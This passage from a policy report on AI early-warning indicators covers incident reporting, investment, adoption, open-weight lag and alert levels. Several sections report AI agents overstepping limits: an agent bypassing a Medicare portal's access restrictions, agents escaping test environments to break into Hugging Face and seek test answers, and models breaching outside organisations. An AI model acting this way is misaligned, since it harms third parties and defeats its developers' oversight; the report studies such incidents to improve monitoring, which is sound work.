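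The system is still taking shape. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state gets the means to verify their claims. The report says that one of California's early choices is how officials should triage incident reports, and that the state will have to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

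In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked officials how to bring loss-of-control incidents under the law. Their recommendations, published on 18 November, include wider incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Similarly, OpenAI wants developers to be required to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

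If California adopts these changes, the number of reports will jump even if AI systems behave as before. The state should keep a separate count under the old definition for a few years so it can compare the figures.

### How long the 2026 cases took to surface

The best-documented delay is in an Australian case in which an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got around restrictions on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance programme, and reached non-public files. In the Hugging Face case, the agents went looking for the solutions to a hacking test they were taking. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had also left their test environments and broken into three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that those tests dated back to April.

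| Case | Event | Developer knew | A government knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 or 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | By 16 July, but not whose agents they were | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July |

OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach 84 days after it happened, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. OpenAI took about 54 days to discover the breach. It then spent about another month on what it called "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

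A legal deadline like California's would have shortened the delay only from 84 days to 70. The 15 days run from discovery, so OpenAI would have had to report by about 27 August. To shorten the delay further, OpenAI would have had to check its agents' activity sooner.

The report was delayed further inside the government. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for tips from the public, and the agency's security staff opened the message almost 36 hours later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents released in November, reports that Australia's signals intelligence agency was first notified on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear until 19 September. A monitoring body could avoid most of this delay with a staffed contact point that every frontier developer knows about, and a rule that the first recipient informs the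 others the same day.

Government agencies can also report late. The agency that runs Medicare's portal must notify the privacy regulator of data breaches. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, auditors found that 71% of its 165 notifications came 50 or more days after it knew of the breach. Someone therefore needs to check whether organisations meet reporting deadlines.

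The Hugging Face intrusion came to light much faster because the company's own AI-based detection system found it, as SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* describes. The company disclosed the intrusion within days and told law enforcement. OpenAI said it became aware of the problem only after that disclosure, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*. Australia's systems, by contrast, had not detected the Medicare breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

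Governments should account for these delays when calculating alert levels. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by about half in 84 days. By the time a government hears of an incident, developers may have considerably more capable models than the one that caused it.

Recent months will also seem to have had fewer incidents than they did. The public learned of the Medicare breach 98 days after it happened. With the same delay, a breach on 1 October 2026 would become public on 7 January 2027, so a lack of known cases from late 2026 is weak evidence that few occurred.

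### Whether incidents come too late to be a warning

Incidents look like a lagging indicator, because the harm has often happened by the time anyone reports it. Waiting for incidents would be indefensible for biological weapons, since the first serious one could be a catastrophe.

Near misses can precede something worse, so aviation authorities collect reports of them. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains that aviation databases distinguish accidents, which cause serious damage or casualties, from precursors and near misses, which expose weaknesses. The United States also has a confidential system for people in aviation to report safety problems. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely used equivalent for AI.

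The Medicare breach would have been a useful near miss if OpenAI had noticed it. The agent reached no patient records, and the acting prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the breach showed that an OpenAI agent without the usual public safeguards would break into an outside system to complete a task. The attack on Hugging Face began 23 days later, and OpenAI might have tightened its controls in time if it had discovered the breach early.

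Near misses are also more common than harmful incidents, which makes trends easier to see. Suppose AI agents take 400 unauthorised actions a year and 1% of them cause harm. If the number of harmful events doubled from 4 to 8, the increase could easily be due to chance. A 15% increase in unauthorised actions, from 400 to 460, would be hard to explain by chance.

The number of near misses is a useful guide to harm only if the two remain related. As models become more capable, a larger share of their unauthorised actions may succeed, so harm could grow while near misses stay level or even decline. A government should therefore track how far each unauthorised action got as well as how many there were.

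Incidents happen after a capability arrives but can come before its most harmful use, so they can be either a lagging or a leading indicator. Near misses in a developer's own tests are especially valuable because they can involve models the public does not have yet.

The main obstacle is getting companies to report near misses at all. Holtzclaw (2026) reports in *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over inadequate safeguards. The suit may be justified, but a company that expects prompt disclosure to end in court has a reason to look less carefully for near misses. One solution would be to bar penalties based on prompt reports of harmless near misses, while keeping full liability for harm and for concealment.

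### What makes a report useful

Most existing databases record too little about each incident to support a warning. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that they mostly contain high-level information, which is enough to classify incidents and spot broad trends. Four more facts about each incident would help an official decide whether a worse one is likely.

| Field | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
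|---|---|---|
| Capability shown | Breaking into a government website | Escaping a test environment and breaking into a company |
| Safeguard that failed | The portal's access restrictions; the agent lacked the usual public safeguards | The isolation of the test; OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safety filters |
| Autonomy | Nobody asked the agent to break in | Agents acted on their own from start to finish |
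| How it was detected | OpenAI's later review of its records | The victim's own monitoring |

The capability a model shows in an incident matters because officials can compare it with evaluation results. If a model does something in an incident that it did not do in tests, the tests probably elicited that ability poorly or did not cover it. Kwon described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated", so it is better evidence of what agents will do than of the limits of their skill.

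A government that knows which safeguard failed can work out who else is at risk. A faulty test environment is a problem for the developer using it and for anyone with a similar set-up. If a safeguard in a released product fails, every customer may be exposed.

The degree of autonomy distinguishes misuse from loss of control. Restricting a criminal's account can stop misuse, but it does nothing about an agent that exceeds its instructions during its developer's own research. Finally, the method of detection indicates how many similar events may have been missed. An event discovered by luck suggests many more undiscovered ones than an event that routine monitoring caught within an hour.

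Reports should also state whether the model was internal and give separate dates for the event and its discovery. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template includes start, end and detection dates but does not formally define them, so an "end date" could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

Asking for all this at once would delay the first report, so the Commission asks only for a likely cause at first and leaves the definitive one to a final report. OpenAI's experience supports this. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company had waited for more facts, and had learned that it is better to inform people with partial information. Yet the reporting framework that OpenAI published in September puts cases affecting third parties on its slow track, with an initial notice "as soon as possible". A firm limit of one or two days for that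 notice would be better, since the affected organisation may still be vulnerable.

### Separating better detection from more events

A rise in reports can be a good sign if it comes from a more thorough search. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began searching billions of past training and test runs for unintended behaviour, and in October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search. The Medicare case and many of the notifications to other organisations came from this kind of review, so they reflect OpenAI looking harder and are not evidence that its agents had become worse in September. Automatic searches also miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

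The easiest check is to sort incidents by the date they happened instead of the date they were reported. If a new search turns up 50 old cases, they then count toward the months in which they happened. Counts for recent months will remain incomplete, but an agency can estimate the missing cases from past reporting delays, as health authorities do during epidemics.

A better check is to apply the same search to old and new records. Suppose a developer's current software finds 5 unauthorised actions per million runs in June's records and 10 in November's. Better detection cannot explain the increase, because the same software searched both months' records. Developers would have to keep their records and search a random sample from each month. Serious breaches may be too rare to appear in a small sample, but minor unauthorised actions should be common enough.

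An agency can also use two independent sources to estimate how many events both have missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way:

estimated total = found by source A × found by source B ÷ found by both

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by developers | 60 | 90 |
| Found by victims | 20 | 20 |
| Found by both | 12 | 18 |
| Known events | 68 | 92 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 100 |

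Known events rise by 35% in this invented example because developers found 90% of the events in the second year instead of 60%. The estimated total does not change. The method assumes that the two sources find events independently, but large breaches are easier for both to notice, which makes the overlap too big and the estimated total too low. An agency must also leave out any victim who learned of the breach only from the developer.

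Where none of this data exists, the mix of minor and serious events gives a rough indication of whether detection has improved or more is going wrong. Better detection should mostly add minor events, because serious ones were already hard to overlook. If serious events increase as fast as minor ones, more is probably going wrong. Burnham's figures on AI-assisted cyberattacks would be easier to interpret if they separated minor attacks from serious ones and included the number of attacks that investigators had checked for signs of AI.

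## Investment, adoption and the spread of capabilities

To calculate an incident rate, a government needs to know how much people use AI. Business surveys and company accounts are the obvious sources. Their figures are also the easiest in this field to obtain, because listed companies publish accounts every quarter, statistical agencies already survey businesses, and collecting the data doesn't require access to a model.

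### What companies spend and earn

Capital spending is money spent on assets that last for years, which for AI companies are mostly data centres and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had over $210 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year. Microsoft recently cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

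Other counts differ. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, gives $207 billion for the same four companies, up from $113 billion. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds Oracle and gives $230.4 billion, up from $105.8 billion. Spending grew by 83% on the first count and 118% on the second. The five-company total for last year is lower than the four-company total, so the two counts must include different things. PYMNTS counts spending on property and equipment, while some companies also include leased equipment. An agency should pick one definition and apply it to past years too.

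Better revenue figures became available in October 2026, when Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. The table uses three news reports on the filing, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (Financial Express, 2026), *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (The Business Times, 2026) and *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (Observer, 2026). The estimate for 2027 comes from *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026).

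| Figure | Value | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts, which an auditor has to check |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Interim accounts, normally unaudited |
| Anthropic's run rate, 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | The company's own calculation |
| Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases | $900.9 billion | Prospectus; much of it runs through 2045 |
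| Capital spending of the four companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company forecasts |
| Capital spending of large cloud companies, 2027 | Up to $1,163 billion | Bank of America estimate |

A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) notes that it differs from reported annual revenue, and for a fast-growing company the difference is large. Anthropic's accounts imply revenue of about $35 billion in the twelve months to the end of September, when its run rate was $71 billion.

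Net losses can be even more misleading. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but about $94 billion of that was an accounting charge caused by a rise in the company's value. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million.

Figures from unnamed sources are the least reliable, though they are sometimes right. The Business Times learned the price of Anthropic's shares from such a source, and the company later confirmed it. Outsiders still depend on leaks and company statements for figures on OpenAI. The company has filed confidentially for a share sale and will probably go public in 2027, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. A government that wants comparable figures before then will have to ask OpenAI for them.

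### How the wording of a survey changes the result

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. In late 2025, about 10% said they used it in producing goods or services. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and about 18% said yes. For example, a bakery whose owner drafts emails with a chatbot could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Combining the two series would make adoption appear to have risen by 80%, although businesses had hardly changed what they did.

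A statistical agency can avoid this by asking a random part of the sample the old question for a year or two after a change. Multiplying the old figures by 1.8 works less well, because the ratio between the two answers probably changes as office uses spread.

The share of firms that use AI also differs from the share of workers those firms employ, which is the figure a labour ministry needs. Suppose a town has 10 firms with 500 employees each, all of which use AI, and 90 firms with 5 employees each, none of which do. Only 10% of the town's firms use AI, but they employ 92% of its workers.

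Surveys of large companies give much higher numbers than the Census Bureau's. When PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 73% expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year and none planned a cut. The two sets of results are compatible, since such companies are a tiny and unusual minority of businesses. The executives also answered between May and July, before investors became more doubtful in the autumn.

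User numbers are an even cruder measure. Sarma and colleagues mention that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but someone who asks it one question a month counts as much as someone who uses it all day. Anthropic's count of customers that spend at least $100,000 a year is more informative. It rose from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 at the end of September 2026.

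### What adoption data are good for

A government can use adoption data to identify who would be affected if something went wrong. If a widely used coding agent turns out to have a serious flaw, figures by sector can help the government decide whether to warn banks or hospitals first. Adoption data also show who depends on a model. Before restricting a model, a government should know which essential services rely on it and whether they could switch to another.

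Adoption is close to what labour policymakers want to measure, and even slow changes in it are useful to them. It is only a rough substitute for the number of tasks when calculating incident rates, because a firm that gives its agents ten times as many tasks still counts as one user.

Adoption gives almost no warning of the next dangerous capability. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability exists, then people use it widely, and finally it has measurable effects on society. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. AI is spreading much faster, but adoption still comes after the capability. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend basing safety and security measures on capabilities, and say that labour and education policies can follow observed economic effects.

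Adoption figures do not measure how dangerous a model is, because a model used only inside the company that built it has no outside users, and a single malicious user can do harm with a dangerous model. For example, a rise from 18% to 25% in the share of American businesses using AI would not show whether the next model can break into a hardened network.

### Whether investment gives early warning

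The case for tracking investment is stronger because companies commit money long before they have the computing capacity. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of commitments falling due in the year to September 2027. It spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so these commitments imply spending at about four times that rate. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua, after investing $88.1 billion this year. Officials can use such plans to learn where computing power will be concentrated, in some cases before satellite images show any construction.

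Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as a highly robust signal, by which they mean that it is consistent and independent, not that it predicts dates accurately. In their view, it shows that the industry believes in near-term progress. Companies are spending heavily on that belief. Cyc, the most ambitious AI project of the 1980s boom, received roughly $500 million over a decade. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together now spend that much on capital every five or six hours.

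The companies' beliefs can still be wrong, and their forecasts are not evidence independent of their spending. A company that expects powerful AI invests heavily, and others then cite its investment as evidence that powerful AI is coming. Sarma and colleagues add that companies may spend because they cannot risk letting a rival get there first. The largest companies also have few other investments that could absorb so much money.

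Spending can also rise without buying much more compute. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of renting AI chips used to fall by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. If all the companies' costs had risen by that much, spending growth of 84% would have bought only about 42% more capacity. In addition, much of the new capacity serves customers.

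A fall in spending would be just as hard to interpret. In November, 52% of the fund managers in a Bank of America survey expected at least one large AI cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months. In the third quarter, Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than their businesses brought in; a year earlier, they had $36.4 billion left over. Anthropic warned investors that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing and may deliver capacity late or not at all if credit becomes scarce. A cut caused by high interest rates would reduce the compute available in 2028 but not the capabilities of the models of 2026.

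Investment is useful for estimating how much compute companies will have in one to three years. It is a poor trigger for alerts about particular dangers, especially because capabilities can accelerate for reasons other than investment, as METR found at Anthropic.

The text of a prospectus can reveal more than the accounts, because a company faces legal claims if it misleads investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company says it will lose to rivals if it does not achieve this. He also thinks the prospectus considerably understates the dangers. An official could read the prospectus in a day, and it helps to explain why AI research automation deserves its own indicators.

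### Revenue as a forecast of capability

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Customers who pay more for AI are probably getting more useful work from it, and competition from open-weight models makes the price more likely to understate the value than overstate it. More revenue also pays for more compute, which leads to better models. By Todd's count, the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. If revenue measures usefulness, AI progress might be accelerating too.

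Todd himself raises the main objection. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so growth in the total sped up simply because Anthropic became a larger part of it. The invented example below, in billions of dollars, shows this for two companies, one with revenue that grows 3.5-fold every year and the other tenfold.

| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth of the total |
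|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 4.8-fold |
| 3 | 24.5 | 50 | 74.5 | 6.2-fold |
| 4 | 86 | 500 | 586 | 7.9-fold |

The growth rate of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue is rising, although neither company's own growth rate is. Todd therefore wanted to see whether Anthropic would keep growing about tenfold a year after overtaking OpenAI or slow to OpenAI's rate. Anthropic's filings now provide early evidence on this.

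| Period in 2026 | Growth | Equivalent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| First to second quarter | 2.4-fold | 35-fold |
| Second to third quarter | 1.47-fold | 4.7-fold |
| October, by run rate | 1.14-fold | 4.9-fold |

So far, Anthropic's growth has slowed most of the way to OpenAI's earlier rate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, notes that the company also returned to an operating loss. The slowdown is not visible in the more common year-on-year comparison, which still shows revenue growing about twelvefold. One quarter is not much evidence, and Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again, though the October figure shows little sign of it.

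This weakens the case for using revenue as a leading indicator. In METR's data, Anthropic's capabilities improved at about twice the earlier pace up to the end of October, so revenue growth slowed while capability growth was unusually fast. One reason is that customers cannot pay for models the company has not released. Another is probably the supply of compute, which Todd had already expected to limit growth, because a company needs more chips to serve many more customers, however good its next model is.

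The AI Futures Project also uses revenue as one of several figures for checking its scenarios against events. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* includes revenue for a fictional leading company alongside descriptions of what the company's models can do. The revenue figures make the scenario easier to test, but a forecast can be right about revenue and wrong about capabilities. For example, coding assistants alone might earn as much as the scenario assumes, even if AI systems have not taken over AI research.

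A bolder method is to extrapolate revenue to a level that only very powerful AI could plausibly earn. Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion would reach $10 trillion in about two years at tenfold annual growth, three at October's pace and almost four at 3.5-fold annual growth. But the $10 trillion threshold is arbitrary, and cheap competitors could keep revenue low even if AI did most of the world's office work. The method also does not help forecast dangerous capabilities, because an AI's ability to attack a network does not depend on sales.

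### How soon a capability spreads

Governments can use measures of spread to anticipate when a capability that one or two companies already have will become available to many people. If it spreads through an open-weight model, the developer can no longer control who uses it.

The usual measure is the open-weight lag. Analysts take the score of an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that did equally well, and count the months between the two releases. Epoch AI estimates that the lag is about four months for general capability. The estimates for cyber capability are somewhat longer:

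- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives 4 to 7 months for the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index.

A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean open-weight models are catching up. The table combines AISI's two lag estimates with its estimates of how fast the length of cyber tasks was doubling at the time.

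| Period | Lag | Doubling time | Task length, as a share of the frontier's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 2025 | 6–10 months | 8 months | 42–59% |
| Mid-2026 | 4–7 months | 4.7 months | 36–55% |

Open-weight models trailed the frontier in ability by about as much in 2026 as in 2025, or slightly more. The time lag shortened because the frontier was advancing faster. Defenders still lost two to three months of preparation time, because they have to be ready when open-weight models gain a particular capability, no matter how far the frontier has moved by then.

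This also explains why a model only months behind the frontier can still look weak. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed significantly below the newest frontier models in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that it still outperformed GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

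Average scores can make the lag look too short when both models score close to the maximum. Fogelson and colleagues discuss measuring reliability by its number of nines, which puts 99.9% one level above 99%. The two scores are less than a percentage point apart, but in an attack with 30 independent steps, a model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes 74% of its attempts, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time completes 97%. Agencies should therefore measure the lag on whole attacks as well as on short tasks.

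### Using the lag as a deadline

Suppose evaluators first measure a dangerous cyber capability in a closed model in April. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model with the same ability will appear between August and November. The table shows how much time defenders have, depending on when they begin.

| Defenders begin | With a 4-month lag | With a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| In February, when the developer finishes training the model | 6 months | 9 months |
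| In April, when evaluators measure the capability | 4 months | 7 months |
| In June, after two months of reporting and discussion | 2 months | 5 months |

A ten-month response would be late in every case. Defenders who began in April would finish the following February, three to six months after the open-weight model came out. They need to prepare such a response when models show precursor abilities, or keep measures ready that take only a few months. Requiring developers to report finished internal models would give defenders two more months in this example, as much as many improvements in evaluation could give them.

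The signal rarely gives a false alarm, because open-weight developers have so far matched closed models within months. A government can therefore count the lag from the date a capability is first measured at the frontier, and plan for the shorter lag. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so the same range suggests that an open-weight model will match its cyber ability between January and April 2027. The NCSC also expects such a model to exist during 2027.

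However, the lag can change. Leading companies might keep their best models internal for longer, which would make it harder for others to learn from the models' outputs. Open-weight developers might also stop releasing the parameters of their strongest models, either by choice or because their governments order them to. An agency should re-estimate the lag with every major open-weight release.

### What the same capability costs

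A capability also spreads when it becomes cheap. The price per token has fallen spectacularly. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reported that the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a general knowledge test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, about 280 times less. But newer models often use far more tokens on each problem, so the price of getting a task done can fall much more slowly:

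cost per solved task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

Here is an invented example:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 |
| Tokens per attempt | 2 million | 12 million |
| Success rate | 50% | 80% |
| Cost per solved task | $40 | $30 |

The price per token falls by 80%, but the cost per solved task falls by only 25%. People who quote token prices and people who pay for AI agents can therefore disagree about how fast AI is getting cheaper, even when both have accurate figures. The cost per solved task matters more for security because it determines how many attacks someone can afford.

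In AISI's Zero Energy test, the median cost per run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about two and a half months later. At those costs, an attacker with $10,000 and unrestricted access could have paid for 23 runs of the earlier model or 59 of the later one. Open-weight models may lower costs further. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that they are much cheaper to run than the closed models they match.

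Costs may not keep falling. Todd estimates that an H100 chip costs about $2 an hour to rent and can do the work of ten people with GPT-5's abilities, or 20 cents per worker-hour. He expects chip rents to rise towards the value of that work as models improve. If rents rose faster than models became more efficient, the same attack would cost more. An agency that records tokens per task and chip rents along with the total cost can tell why the cost has changed.

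## Choosing a set of indicators and setting alert levels

If an agency tracks ten independent indicators, each with a false alarm rate of 10%, at least one of them will signal in 65% of quiet quarters. With twenty indicators, the figure is 88%. Officials who get an alert almost every quarter will soon stop paying attention, so a government needs a small set of indicators and a rule for what each one triggers. It can choose them in seven steps:

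1. List the dangerous events.
2. Write down what must be true before each event can happen.
3. Attach one early and one confirming indicator to each event.
4. Fix the alert levels and the action that each one triggers.
5. Set the reporting interval.
6. Name the people who receive each alert.
7. Decide what to stop collecting.

### From events to indicators

Each event on the list should be specific enough that two officials would agree on whether it had happened. "AI becomes dangerous" is too vague. The table shows the first three steps for five possible events.

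| Dangerous event | What must be true first | Early indicator | Confirming indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent takes over a well-defended company network without human help | A model can do every step, and an attacker can get past its safeguards | Average number of steps completed in simulated attacks | A model completes a whole attack on a new test network |
| A novice makes a biological weapon with AI's help | A model knows the laboratory methods, and a novice can follow its instructions | Scores on written laboratory tests | A randomised trial with novices |
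| AI research speeds up so much that other warnings come too late | AI can do long research tasks, and the developer has the compute to run many agents | Success rates on developers' real research tasks | Faster growth in internal models' scores, which outsiders have checked |
| A developer loses control of its agents | Agents exceed their instructions, and the developer's controls fail | Unauthorised actions per million runs | An agent breaks into an outside system |
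| Anyone can download a model that can attack networks | A closed model has the ability, and other developers can reproduce it | The first closed model to pass the test | The first open-weight model to pass it |

Many of the conditions in the second column concern safeguards, people or compute rather than the model's capabilities. Such conditions are easy to leave out. Stelling and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind's framework because it monitors capability levels but no other indicators of risk.

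A government can tolerate an early indicator that is wrong fairly often if it triggers only actions that take little money or effort, but a confirming indicator has to measure something close to the harm itself.

### How the indicator families compare

The table scores each family of indicators from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). A high cost score means the indicator is cheap. The scores are the author's judgement of conditions in late 2026, and a reader could reasonably change many of them by a point.

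| Indicator family | Lead time | Link to danger | Coverage | Resistance to gaming | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and chips | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Training compute of each model | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Tests for precursor abilities | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Tests of the full dangerous capability | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Time horizons and capability indices | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| AI research automation | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
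| Incidents and near misses | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Investment | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Adoption | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Spread to open-weight models | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

An indicator that scores 1 for its link to danger should not trigger an alert about a particular capability. Data centres and investment can still help an agency decide which developers to watch. The agency should not rank indicators by their total scores, because cheap data would then make up for a weak link to danger, putting investment ahead of precursor tests and research automation last.

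A government can change the coverage score more than any other. Research automation gets a 1 because only one company has let outsiders examine it in depth, but a legal duty to report could raise the score to 4. Coverage can also fall suddenly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models such as Gemini 4 Argon, and Britain confirmed only in October that AISI was testing them again. An agency that depends on a foreign government's permission needs some indicators that it can collect without that permission.

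### Alert levels, actions and recipients

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, a 2025 paper on government-led AI projects, argues that the threshold for reporting a capability should be lower than the one at which the risk becomes unacceptable. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) therefore implies at least two levels for each event. For the takeover of a company network, they might look like this:

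| | First alert | Second alert |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | A model completes half the steps of a realistic attack on average | A model completes the whole attack, in a test or an incident |
| Action | Test the developer's newest models in depth and confidentially warn operators of critical networks | Start emergency security work and decide whether to seek a delay in the model's release |
| Who acts | Head of the testing agency | The responsible minister |
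| Deadline | One week | Two weeks, with written reasons if the minister decides against action |

The right alert level depends on how long the response takes, which officials often have to guess. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* describes Britain's National Capabilities Assessment, which tests how well the whole government can respond to a crisis. A similar rehearsal would help establish whether the emergency security work takes five months or ten.

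A government can publish its alert levels without publishing its tests. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) cites the precedent of export control, where American rules publicly stated which encryption key lengths needed a licence while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The current American approach is more secretive, because the White House has said it will keep its framework for AI models secret. A June executive order told a group led by the National Security Agency to design that framework, which would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release.

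Alerts should go to named officials with deputies, because a message to a general inbox can go unread. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended in August 2026 that the US testing centre have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after a report of a serious incident, according to De Mooy.

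The last step is to stop collecting figures that no alert or decision depends on, and figures that no longer measure what they used to. METR had to abandon the design of its second trial of how AI affects programmers' speed. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. This probably made the measured speed-up too low, since the developers who gained most from AI were likely to be among those who refused. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. An agency with such a series should end or redesign it, even if that leaves a gap in the data.

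### What two signals mean together

A signal from one indicator with an 80% catch rate and a 10% false alarm rate raises a 5% chance of a dangerous event to about 30%. If a second, independent indicator with the same rates also signals, the chance rises to about 77%. Each signal multiplies the odds by 8 (80% divided by 10%), so two signals raise the odds from 1 to 19 to 64 to 19. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 quarters.

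| Indicators that signal | Quarters with an event | Quiet quarters | Chance of an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Exactly one | 16 | 171 | 9% |
| Neither | 2 | 769.5 | 0.3% |

If the chance of harm is 77%, an action that would fully prevent the harm is worth taking when the harm would cost at least 1.3 times as much as the action. But a government that always waits for both signals will miss 18 of the 50 events. If it acts on either signal, it will miss only 2, but it will also act in about 180 quiet quarters. The government should therefore take cheap actions when either indicator gives a signal, and normally wait for both before taking expensive ones.

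When only one of the two indicators signals, the chance is 9%, compared with 30% if that indicator were the only one tracked, because the lack of a signal from the other is also evidence. The 9% figure applies only if the other indicator has had time to react. An early indicator should change first, so a confirming test that nobody has run yet does not count as the lack of a signal.

### Checking for shared sources

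The 77% figure assumes that the two indicators' errors are independent. If both use the same benchmarks, leaked test questions could trigger both. If the second indicator always repeats the first, the chance stays at 30%. If it repeats half of the first one's false alarms and 90% of its correct warnings, two signals would raise the chance to 43%.

To check for this, an agency should trace each indicator back to its raw data and list the test questions, the models, the testers and the company that supplied the figures. In November 2026, Infobae, The Indian Express and ETV Bharat all reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but all three were describing METR's study. The study's estimate of 1.9 times and Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7 times come from the same company index, so the three articles and two estimates all rest on one set of internal scores and are not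 five independent confirmations.

If two indices share only some of their benchmarks, the agency can remove the shared ones and recalculate. It can also check how often two indicators gave false alarms in the same quarter. Over 40 quarters with no real change to detect, two independent indicators that each have a 10% false alarm rate would do so 0.4 times on average. Three such coincidences would be strong evidence of a shared weakness.

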